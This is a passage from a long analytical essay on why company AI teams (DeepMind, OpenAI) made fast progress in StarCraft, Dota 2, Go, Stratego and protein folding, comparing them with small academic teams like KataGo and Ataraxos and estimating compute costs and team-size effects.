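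Both matches used a single map and only one of the game's three races, and it was not the race TLO normally played. The professionals also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so neither could learn from one game how it would play in the next. Libratus's opponents had 20 days to look for weaknesses, so their defeat is stronger evidence than AlphaStar's wins.

Players also disputed whether the conditions were fair. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa, and DeepMind presented this as evidence that it won through better decisions. Critics replied that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions a minute in short bursts during battles. Nearly all of its actions were also precise, while human counts include many redundant clicks. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around. In January 2019 MaNa beat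 a version that had to use the camera, but DeepMind had trained that version for only about a week, so its defeat does not show how much the wider view had helped.

In response to the criticism, DeepMind made the final version use a camera and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played all three races anonymously on Blizzard's European ladder, against people who had agreed that they might face it. It won 61 of 90 games and, with every race, reached Grandmaster, a league reserved for the top 200 players in a region.

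Grandmaster still includes players well below the world's best, and AlphaStar never played a formal match against a reigning champion under these limits. It won most of a few informal games against Joona Sotala (Serral), a former world champion, at Blizzard's convention in November 2019. But he was using a demonstration machine without his own equipment, so the games are weak evidence of how AlphaStar compares with the best players.

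In StarCraft, effort rose at the same time as progress sped up. It is hard to say how far AlphaStar was ahead of trend, because the bots with a long record played the original game and AlphaStar played the sequel, so they share no rating like the one Christiano used to estimate DeepMind's lead in Go. The timing also doesn't show which change mattered, because DeepMind arrived with more people, far more computing power, newer learning methods and Blizzard's records of human games. Imitating those games alone made AlphaStar better than most human players. StarCraft is consistent with the neglect explanation, but it would look much the same if the new methods had caused most of the progress.

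### Dota 2

Researchers had hardly worked on Dota 2 before OpenAI chose it. In the game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero from a large roster. The game came with scripted practice opponents, and hobbyists had written some bots, but there was no long-running bot contest.

OpenAI began with a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and its program beat the professional Danil Ishutin (Dendi) in August 2017. A year later its five-player program, OpenAI Five, lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the game's world championship. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

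The match against OG used a reduced version of the game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of the full 117, and OpenAI excluded items that let one player control several units. OpenAI Five also received its information directly from the game's software instead of reading the screen. OG had little experience with these rules, while OpenAI Five had trained under them for months. Two games are also a small sample, since a given team would win both against an equally strong opponent a quarter of the time. The public games show that OpenAI Five was far better than ordinary players, but they are weaker evidence of how it compared with the best.

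Here too, effort and progress rose at the same time, and OpenAI's work accounted for nearly all the effort that had ever gone into the game. The toy model from earlier doesn't help, because when previous effort is close to zero, the predicted speed-up can be arbitrarily large. Without a series of earlier scores, nobody can tell whether OpenAI Five was ahead of trend.

The only available comparison is within the project. OpenAI attributed the improvement between the defeats of August 2018 and the win over OG mainly to an eightfold increase in training compute. That is decent evidence that more computing power made this design stronger, but it doesn't show how quickly a few academics would have progressed if they had taken up the game in 2013.

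## Why can one company team outpace many academic labs?

Academics probably spent more on salaries than DeepMind did, so a bigger salary budget can't explain why DeepMind beat them at predicting protein structures. Among the reasons for DeepMind's success, AlQuraishi ranked talent first and organisation second, ahead of computing power and other resources. He was a competitor judging from outside, but he described specific differences, some of which would have cost a university very little to copy.

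### How DeepMind's team worked differently

AlQuraishi complained in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that academic groups withheld their discoveries until after each CASP, so the field pooled its knowledge only once every two years. Machine learning groups typically share results within months. Researchers had come to rely on CASP when few of them knew how to keep test answers out of their training data, and a blind contest guarded against inflated claims. By 2018 AlQuraishi thought most groups could run fair tests themselves, and he had published a standard dataset to help them.

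The delay adds up when one group's idea depends on another's. Suppose four labs each make one advance, and each advance after the first builds on the previous one. Results then have to pass between labs three times. If labs share results every two years, this can mean up to six years of waiting. If they share every three months, the wait is at most nine months, and four people in one office would hardly wait at all.

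AlQuraishi's main example is the rival to AlphaFold 1 that Xu's and Zhang's groups might have built by combining their methods. If he is right, the two groups could have come close to DeepMind by talking to each other, at almost no extra cost, though he called this highly speculative. Academic groups also did not always keep to the two-year cycle, since Xu's and Baker's groups both published new methods without waiting for the next results. AlQuraishi had not seen DeepMind's team at work and only presumed that it exchanged results "on a very regular basis".

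Sharing more would have been risky for the academics, because their careers depend on individual credit. A young biologist needs papers as first author, which normally means having done most of the work. The abstract that described AlphaFold 2 for the 2020 contest had 18 joint first authors, which AlQuraishi took as a sign of incentives that universities don't have. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he concluded that academic groups can never coordinate as DeepMind does. That goes too far, since thousands of university physicists share work and credit at the Large Hadron Collider. But physicists had to collaborate because no single lab could build a collider, whereas a protein lab could always work alone.

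DeepMind's researchers were also professionals who could stay in the same job for years, with little administrative work. University labs lose their students and postdocs just as they become experienced, which AlQuraishi accepts as part of training scientists. Stable staff probably explain less of DeepMind's success than they seem to, because its team had experience in machine learning but was new to proteins, and it still beat labs that had worked on them for decades. Newcomers may even have an advantage. Baten (2025) found that teams with a high share of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers, meaning papers that draw attention away from the work they build on.

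The shortage of research engineers was partly a result of how the field was divided, and not only of a lack of money. At the salaries assumed earlier, ten engineers would have cost $3 million a year, or 15% of what the whole field spent on people, but 40 labs would have had only one engineer for every four of them. A single organisation with the same total budget could have afforded a proper engineering team.

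DeepMind could also test a design quickly, drop it and try another. The academic labs together had considerable computing power and must have tried many designs too, but each learned mainly from its own failures. AlQuraishi complained that groups kept having to redo work others had already done.

All these differences were present in one team, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Other companies are a rough comparison, because they could also offer good pay, engineers and stable jobs. Yet Tencent and Microsoft finished far behind AlphaFold 2 in 2020, and Facebook's StarCraft team lost to three hobbyists working alone. In poker, university groups that competed in a yearly contest overtook professional players without a company team. These results fit AlQuraishi's view that the particular people matter most, but that view is hard to test because outsiders usually recognise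 such people only after they have succeeded.

### Do large and small teams make different kinds of discoveries?

The best-known research on team size seems to favour small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared papers, patents and software by team size. The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* gives the sample for the 2019 *Nature* version as 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. The software result has a narrower basis, since only 26,900 projects in the 2017 version had the links needed for the analysis.

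Wu and colleagues used the *disruption index*, which looks at how later papers cite a given paper:

$$D=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}$$

Here *N_F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *N_B* is the number that cite both, and *N_R* is the number that cite only the sources. If 50 later papers cite the paper but not its sources, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the sources, the index is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it developed that work further.

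As teams grew from one person to 50, their average disruption rank fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes, so differences in the kinds of work scientists do could explain only part of it. The effect also appears between one and ten people, as the sociologist John Walsh pointed out in The Conversation, so it would apply even to a team as small as DeepMind's in 2018.

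DeepMind's success is consistent with this, because Wu and colleagues describe large teams as good at solving acknowledged problems, and predicting protein structures had been one for fifty years. They also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Academic protein labs depend on such grants, so they may have had the disadvantages of small teams without being more disruptive. The evidence is weakest for AI itself. Computer science was one of the few exceptions to the pattern, possibly because the data left out conference papers, where most of the field's important work appears.

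Other researchers dispute the finding. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after controlling for the length of reference lists and the number of citations. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu reproduced this result but traced it to the five-year period over which Petersen's group had counted citations. Over ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. Lin and colleagues attributed this to small teams' papers taking longer to attract attention.

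Huang and Xie (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Large teams cite more sources, and the more sources a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite it together with at least one of them, which lowers its disruption score. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored higher instead of lower, whether Huang and Xie counted citations over two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. On this index, the mean score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

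Lin, Yang and Wu replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) that the new index makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its sources has 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that source is at least 0.8, however closely the paper built on it. Most reference lists contain many such little-cited sources, and their high scores dominate the average. For example, a paper that won its lead author's group a Nobel Prize extended another team's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

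That is a strong objection to the new index, but it does not restore the original finding, because Huang and Xie also found the reverse pattern with the old index. Lin and colleagues answer that large teams write more of the strongly developmental papers, even among papers with equally long reference lists. This covers only one end of the scale. Large teams could also write more of the highly disruptive papers, just as Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both ends.

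Neither side can say what would happen if the same scientists worked in a larger team, and Huang and Xie explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from their result. The studies also count authors regardless of who employs them, so they can't show whether ten people in one company achieve more than ten people spread across three university labs, which is the comparison that matters for AlphaFold.

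### How large is the gap between universities and companies now?

Universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations are known, and companies produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, while universities produced one and five were joint projects between the two. These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because companies publish less of their research and the list of notable models favours systems with record performance, which usually require a lot of computing power. Still, universities clearly don't lack people who work on AI.

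Academic labs lack computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

University systems are growing much more slowly. The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers about 50 leading universities, puts the growth of their systems at about 18% a year, compared with 78% for industry. At those rates, university capacity would slightly more than double in five years, while industry's would grow almost eighteenfold.

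What this gap prevents depends on the project. Empire AI, a computing centre that several New York universities share, had 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips in its first phase, as CMSWire reported. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a third of that speed, all 96 would finish a computation the size of AlphaFold 2's final training run in

$$\frac{2\times10^{21}}{96\times10^{15}\times\frac{1}{3}}\approx 62{,}500\text{ seconds},$$

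or about 17 hours. Many research groups have to share those chips, and the calculation leaves out all the failed experiments. But a university consortium could now afford a project like AlphaFold 2 if its members agreed to make it a priority. Training a leading general-purpose model is another matter, since companies plan single sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Salaries are harder to compare, but companies have long hired leading deep learning researchers away from universities. To partly remedy this, the consulting firm BCG (2026) suggests that universities work with *focused research organisations*. These are independent teams, usually non-profit, that employ scientists and engineers full-time to solve one well-defined problem within a few years. BCG recommends that universities lend them facilities and send them postdocs, and warns that those that don't may lose their best researchers.

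Such organisations could be a good test of AlQuraishi's explanation, because they copy much of the company model without a company's wealth. If they regularly outpaced larger academic fields, organisation would look more important than money. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of their results with those of ordinary labs, and this kind of organisation is too new for a convincing one.

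### Where did the company teams get their ideas?

Company teams often scaled up ideas that came from small groups, such as Monte Carlo tree search in Go and co-evolution in proteins. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data, with large teams building on earlier successful work by small ones. The small group could also be at a company. Four researchers at Microsoft, for example, developed residual networks, which improved both Go programs and protein predictions.

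*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), a comparison of AI papers, points to a similar division of labour. Teams with industry members produced more of the highly cited, record-setting models, while purely academic teams wrote less conventional papers. Industry teams also scored higher on disruption, which suggests that companies do more than refine other people's ideas. That result deserves less weight because researchers dispute how to measure disruption.

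AlQuraishi called DeepMind's approach "fast and focused" and thought it much better suited to answering questions than to finding them. He wrote that defining the question is the interesting part in most of biology, but that structure prediction was an exception. He therefore wanted more projects organised like DeepMind's, perhaps in climate science, but thought it would be short-sighted to organise all research that way.

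AlQuraishi also worried that solving the problem so quickly would crowd out other ideas. If DeepMind had taken ten years instead of four, other labs would probably have published many of its ideas along the way, along with some it never thought of. A few of those might have been useful far beyond proteins. Once somebody has solved a problem, it becomes hard to publish a different solution, even an instructive one. AlQuraishi still preferred having AlphaFold 2 to having those alternatives. Nobody can check how valuable they would have been, and contest scores would not reflect their loss.

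### Companies choose problems that suit them

Hassabis said that DeepMind likes well-defined problems with clear goals and measures of success. AlQuraishi inferred three more criteria from its record: plenty of representative data, a difficulty that is mainly one of machine learning, and a result that will make headlines. Structure prediction met all of these criteria by the late 2010s. The step-by-step process by which a protein folds did not, because researchers had almost no measurements to test predictions against and no clear measure of success. AlQuraishi thought academics could safely work on that problem, despite serious competition from established industrial labs, because he did not expect DeepMind to make comparable progress on it within five years.

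This selection makes company teams look better than they would on a random problem. Suppose companies try ten problems, make fast progress on three and announce only those. Outsiders would see three successes in three attempts and might conclude that a company can speed up any field it enters. The failure of Facebook's StarCraft bot is public mainly because the bot entered an open contest. AlQuraishi noted that even when a project succeeds, outsiders hear about one polished result but not the approaches that failed. Secrecy has not eased since. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

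A company may also enter a field when progress there has already become easier, and then get credit for gains it didn't cause. Protein-prediction scores, for example, were already rising before DeepMind's first contest, so some of the later progress would have come without DeepMind. But the other teams in the 2020 contest worked on the same proteins at the same time and had the same public data, so DeepMind's choice of problem can't explain why AlphaFold 2 finished so far ahead.

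## Can small teams reach superhuman play on small budgets?

Small teams have repeated some of the companies' results at a fraction of the cost, and in a few games they were the first to beat the best humans. Those firsts are stronger evidence about the neglect explanation than the repeats are, because they show that a small team can find the method itself. People who repeat a result already know that it is possible and roughly which design works, so they avoid most of the failed experiments. A low-budget repeat shows how little computation is enough once the method is public.

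### Repeating DeepMind's results in Go

In 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program based on the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Facebook then trained a new version from scratch on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. The new version beat the original in 60% of their games. Facebook AI (2019) published the code and 20 million training games, but acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the training.

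Four months later, one engineer had overtaken it. David Wu worked at the trading firm Jane Street and had started his program, KataGo, as a personal project outside work. He wrote on Jane Street's blog that the company had helped him carry out the training runs. David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo's main run took 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type that Facebook had used. The ratio between the two runs is

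$$\frac{2{,}000\times13.5\times24}{27\times19\times24}=\frac{648{,}000\text{ GPU-hours}}{12{,}312\text{ GPU-hours}}\approx53,$$

which Wu rounds to 50. At the $1 to $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for AlphaGo, KataGo's run would have cost roughly $12,000 to $37,000.

KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. The main evidence that KataGo was superhuman is these wins, combined with ELF OpenGo's record against professionals.

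Most of the saving seems to have come from better training methods. A program that learns by self-play gets one result per game, a win or a loss, which is very little information about some 200 moves. Wu also had KataGo predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, its ownership errors are concentrated there, so training corrects the mistake faster. Without these extra predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

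Another technique varies how long the program searches for a move during training. Long searches give it better examples of good moves, but short ones let it finish more games and so learn more about who wins. For most of the main run, KataGo did a full search of 1,000 simulated continuations on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 200 on the rest. It learned which moves to prefer only from the full searches. The average was 400 continuations per turn, so the same computation produced about 2.5 times as many games as full searches on every turn would have. Without this technique, training took 1.37 times as long.

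Third, Wu added layers that summarise the entire board and pass the summary back to every point. Most layers in a Go network combine information only from neighbouring points, but a fight in one corner can depend on stones in another. Without the added layers, training took 1.6 times as long.

Together with three other improvements, these techniques account for a factor of about 9, which leaves a factor of 5 to 6 to explain. Wu suspects that his tests understated the improvements, because they lasted only two days and several techniques were still becoming more useful. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Programming errors also mattered. According to a later Jane Street post, the 19-day run, which included major bug fixes, passed the result of an earlier one-week run in just over three days.

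Leela Zero, an open-source project, also reached superhuman play, training for more than a year on volunteers' GPUs. Its later networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo, though Wu estimates that KataGo needed only about a tenth of the computation to reach the same strength. Leela Zero had no large budget of its own, but it used substantial computing power in total. Rémi Coulom, the developer of Crazy Stone, also returned to Go with a self-taught program called Crazy Zero. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Crazy Zero reached superhuman level on limited hardware, partly by learning to predict territory, much as KataGo did.

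### Six academics and Stratego

A small team's program beat the best humans at the board game Stratego after a large company team had tried to do so. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the opponent's pieces stand, but usually learn a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus kept track of every hand the opponent might hold, but it is impossible to track every possible arrangement in Stratego.

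DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, had 34 authors, including Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who looked for weaknesses in successive versions. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes training the program on 1,024 TPU nodes. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website for Stratego players, and took third place in the site's rankings. This was a big advance over earlier programs, which had only reached amateur level. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of the eight it faced.

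But DeepNash had not beaten the top humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that most players had left Gravon by then, and that the final 2022 ranking listed only 25. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program and had an interest in pointing this out, but DeepNash's later record supports them. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

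The rival program, Ataraxos, had six authors at four American universities. They tested it against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The 20 games took three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been

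$$\frac{16+1}{2^{16}}\approx0.00026.$$

This treats the games as independent, but Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next. That should have helped him, not the program. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

### How Ataraxos works

In games where players hide information, self-play easily gets stuck cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that often plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then to beat paper with scissors, and soon returns to rock. The usual remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty for straying from a reference strategy such as random play. The penalty damps the cycle but also keeps the program short of the best strategy.

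DeepNash kept the strength of the penalty fixed. Once learning settled, it took the resulting strategy as the new reference and started again. Ataraxos instead weakens the penalty during training and shrinks its learning steps to match. Early on, the strong penalty makes large steps safe, so the program improves quickly. Training would be far too slow if the steps were small from the beginning. Later, the weak penalty lets the program get closer to the best strategy, while small steps keep it from circling.

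During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move by searching:

1. A *belief network* guesses the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do this from self-play games, where the true ranks were available.
2. The program samples many arrangements that fit these guesses. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward by up to 40 moves, choosing the moves for both sides itself.
3. It estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches and averages these estimates for each candidate move.
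4. It treats the averages as if they came from training, makes one more learning step that applies only to the current decision, and picks a move from the updated strategy.

The program samples arrangements, so it never has to go through all of them. Perolat and colleagues had left this kind of search out of DeepNash because existing techniques did not work with so many possibilities. Search raised Ataraxos's rating by about 120 Elo, but more than half of that gain disappeared when Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with guesses that assumed the opponent moved at random. Most of Ataraxos's strength came from training, and it would still have been strong without any search.

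### What Ataraxos cost

The main training run used 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for a week, and the belief network used four for four days:

$$(16\times7\times24)+(4\times4\times24)=2{,}688+384=3{,}072\text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, or at most $2.60 per GPU-hour. They estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. That figure is less certain because it relies on a DeepNash co-author's recollection that training took two to three months.

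Sokota and colleagues calculate that Ataraxos's main run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. Ataraxos needed only about 160 million games, 34 times fewer than DeepNash's 5.5 billion. Each game also cost about 1/15 as much to play and learn from, partly because they used newer chips than DeepMind had and wrote a simulator that ran on the GPUs themselves. They also trained only on moves that seemed to matter for the result, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster.

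If we include salaries, the gap is much smaller. Suppose every author worked on their program for a year, at the salaries assumed earlier of $100,000 for an academic and $300,000 at DeepMind. Ataraxos would have cost about $610,000 and DeepNash between $13 million and $15 million, or 22 to 24 times as much. These totals leave out failed experiments. Ataraxos was a small project by DeepMind's standards, but the figure of a few thousand dollars covers only a tiny part of its cost.

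Sokota and colleagues also used the method to beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per side. With the same techniques, they set new records for programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

### Other firsts by small teams

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, raise armies and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area around their own territory and has half a second per move. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play it on four GPUs for seven days. That is 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The other experiments they report took more than four times as much computing time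 as this final run.

They then let the program play on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026, and it came first in all ten weekly standings. Including a few later games, it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The longer record is strong evidence because the human had over 200 games to find a weakness. The 50 games against the other player are less conclusive, since a program only as strong as that player would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The program was better than the best players, but it still lost about 30% of its games against humans in the top rating band.

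Generals.io had thousands of players but had attracted few researchers. One of the two strongest earlier programs used hand-written rules, and Straka and Schmid had published the other the year before. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the project's web page, traces the work back to a master's thesis. Fast progress here fits the neglect explanation, except that the sudden rise in effort came from three people instead of a company. Stratego is harder to explain this way, because DeepMind had already put dozens of people on it.

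Another example is Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play in this game. Sandholm earlier co-developed Pluribus, whose final training run was very cheap.

The oldest precedent is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that one researcher, Gerald Tesauro, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, more than twenty years before AlphaGo. It improved by playing against itself and came close to the best humans, though it was not clearly better than them. Perolat and colleagues trace the use of reinforcement learning (learning from wins and losses) in two-player games back to TD-Gammon.

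The table compares the projects whose training time is known at least roughly.

| Program | Authors | Hardware for final training | Chip-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 7 | 2,000 GPUs, about 13.5 days | 648,000 | repeated DeepMind's result |
| KataGo | 1 | about 27 GPUs, 19 days | 12,300 | passed ELF OpenGo |
| DeepNash | 34 | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months | about 1.5–2.2 million node-hours | below the top humans |
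| Ataraxos | 6 | 16 GPUs for 7 days, 4 for 4 days | 3,072 | first to beat the top human |
| Generals.io program | 3 | 4 GPUs, 7 days | 672 | first to beat the top humans |

The chips differ in speed, so the hours are only a rough guide to the amount of computation.

### How much did the small teams inherit?

These teams may have needed little money only because others had already paid for the difficult research. This is largely true of KataGo. AlphaGo and AlphaZero motivated Wu, who used AlphaZero's basic design and took one of his improvements, predicting the opponent's reply, from Facebook's Darkforest. His employer also had GPUs to spare. KataGo shows that DeepMind's result could be achieved with less computing power than DeepMind used, but it doesn't show that an engineer at a trading firm would have discovered the method in 2016.

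Ataraxos also had connections to industry. Its six authors all worked at universities, but some of its ideas came from a wider group that included people with experience of much larger projects. Sokota was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced the idea of matching the penalty to the size of the learning steps. His co-authors included Marc Lanctot, one of DeepNash's authors at DeepMind, and Noam Brown. Brown also helped to write the 2024 paper behind Ataraxos's search, as did David Wu.

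People and ideas also moved from universities to companies. Neil Burch worked on the poker programs Cepheus and DeepStack before he co-authored DeepNash. Lisý and Schmid, two of the three people who wrote the Generals.io program, had also worked on DeepStack, and Schmid also has a post at a company. Straka and colleagues took two of their most useful techniques from Ataraxos, so one university team was building on another's work.

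The hardware is harder to separate from industrial spending. Nvidia developed the H100, and could sell a chip that fast at that price because companies were buying such chips in large numbers. Ataraxos's budget would have bought much less computing power in 2015. But nearly everyone in the field had access to these chips by 2025, so they can't explain why this team succeeded.

The objection is therefore weaker for Ataraxos than for KataGo. DeepMind knew the published methods at least as well as the academics did, employed some of the people who had developed them and had spent millions of dollars on computation. If inherited knowledge and hardware had been enough, DeepNash should have had the advantage. DeepNash lacked a way to search with so much hidden information and a more efficient way to train, and a small team found both. But that team had three more years and could learn from what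 DeepNash had and had not achieved.

### Does a large budget bring the first result forward?

DeepMind's large budget probably sped up progress in Go. KataGo's main run came more than three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and it used methods that DeepMind had published in the meantime. Without DeepMind, small teams would have had to find those methods themselves, and at the old pace Go programs would not have reached Lee's level until about 2023. DeepMind's money may therefore have saved several years, even though the result was later cheap to repeat.

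Such spending does not guarantee success. In Stratego, DeepNash reached a high level three years before Ataraxos, but more computation did not take it past the best humans. DeepMind might have got there with another year of work, or Sokota's team might have finished earlier with a larger budget. Sokota and colleagues think that networks with a better memory for the course of a game could make Ataraxos stronger still, given enough computing power. A richer team can try more such designs at once, which matters most before anyone knows which one works.

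Successes like KataGo prove that a large budget isn't always necessary, but we can't use them to estimate the odds for a small team that takes up an unsolved game. For every KataGo there may be dozens of personal projects that failed, and their developers rarely write papers about them.

All of these programs could also generate training data cheaply, since a computer can play millions of games against itself. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. AlphaFold had no such simulator and had to learn from expensive laboratory measurements.

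## Could earlier investment have brought these results years sooner?

Suppose a company had hired a team the size of AlphaGo's in 2000 and kept it working on Go, and another company had done the same for protein structures. Suppose also that everything people invented outside those two fields still arrived when it actually did. Each team could then finish only when the last necessary part was available and it had had time to put the parts together:

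$$T=\max(T_{\text{hardware}},\,T_{\text{methods}},\,T_{\text{data}})+d$$

The three dates in brackets are when the hardware, methods and data became good enough, and *d* is the development time after the last of these dates. Extra effort in a field shortens *d* and brings forward any of these requirements that the field produces itself, but doesn't speed up those that come from elsewhere. If the last requirement to be met came from elsewhere, extra effort could save at most *d*.

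The formula is too strict, because one part can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, KataGo's more efficient training methods would have made it practical to train strong Go programs on older chips.

### Which part did Go have to wait for?

| Part | Year | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | computer Go |
| Convenient software for general computing on GPUs | 2007 | the graphics chip industry |
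| Success of deep convolutional networks | 2012 | image recognition |
| First deep convolutional networks for Go | 2014 | an academic group and members of the later AlphaGo team |
| Residual networks | 2015 | image recognition |

A *convolutional network* detects the same small patterns everywhere on a grid, which suits a Go board as well as a photograph. Such networks existed long before 2012, when a deep one trained on GPUs won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

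The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol did not use residual networks, so waiting for them did not delay that win. Records of human games were probably not the limit either. AlphaGo learned from them at first, but KataGo became superhuman without any. That leaves deep convolutional networks as the last component to come from outside Go research. AlphaGo beat Lee about three and a half years after these networks succeeded at ImageNet, so on this reckoning more spending on Go could have brought the win forward by at most that long.

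Some of this delay was avoidable. Go researchers took about two years to present results with deep convolutional networks. If DeepMind's effort began two years before the match against Fan Hui, as assumed earlier, it began in autumn 2013. The same team starting in autumn 2012 would have beaten Lee about a year sooner. A team that had worked on Go since 2000 would already have had a good search program and a way to test new versions, which might have saved another year. This calculation is loose, but one to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the avoidable delay in Go.

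Employing twenty people to achieve that gain, at the assumed salary of $300,000, would have cost $72 million between 2000 and 2012, nearly all of it before the decisive part existed. A sponsor who only wanted to beat the champion would have done better to wait.

### What would the computation have cost in 2006?

Even with the right methods, a team in 2006 would have had to pay far more for computing power. KataGo's main run makes a convenient example because Wu reported its hardware in detail. It took about 12,300 GPU-hours in 2019, worth $12,000 to $37,000 at $1 to $3 per hour. Epoch AI analysed 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and found that the speed a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years. Going back 13 years therefore multiplies the price by

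$$2^{13/2.46}\approx39,$$

which gives $480,000 to $1.4 million. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | GPUs it describes | Price in 2006 | Price in 2010 | Price in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 years | those common in machine learning | $960,000–2.9 million | $250,000–750,000 | $130,000–380,000 |
| 2.46 years | all models | $480,000–1.4 million | $160,000–470,000 | $90,000–270,000 |
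| 2.95 years | the best value in each month | $260,000–780,000 | $100,000–310,000 | $64,000–190,000 |
| 4.4 years | an older estimate from 2019 | $95,000–290,000 | $51,000–150,000 | $37,000–110,000 |

Epoch AI considers doubling times below two or above three years implausible, which rules out the last row. A separate dataset points to the same middle value. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years, while their prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed per dollar then doubled every

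$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{1.67}-\frac{1}{5.03}}\approx2.5\text{ years}.$$

For the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks often use, the same calculation gives about two years, and a 2006 price of $1.1 million to $3.3 million. (The reward for waiting has grown since then. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.)

A team that only wanted to beat the best humans could have stopped training early. By Wu's rough estimate, KataGo played like a strong professional after 1.75 days and was superhuman after 7.5. It used at most 20 GPUs for the first two days and 28 after that, so it became superhuman within about 4,700 GPU-hours. At 39 times the 2019 price, those GPU-hours would cost $180,000 to $550,000.

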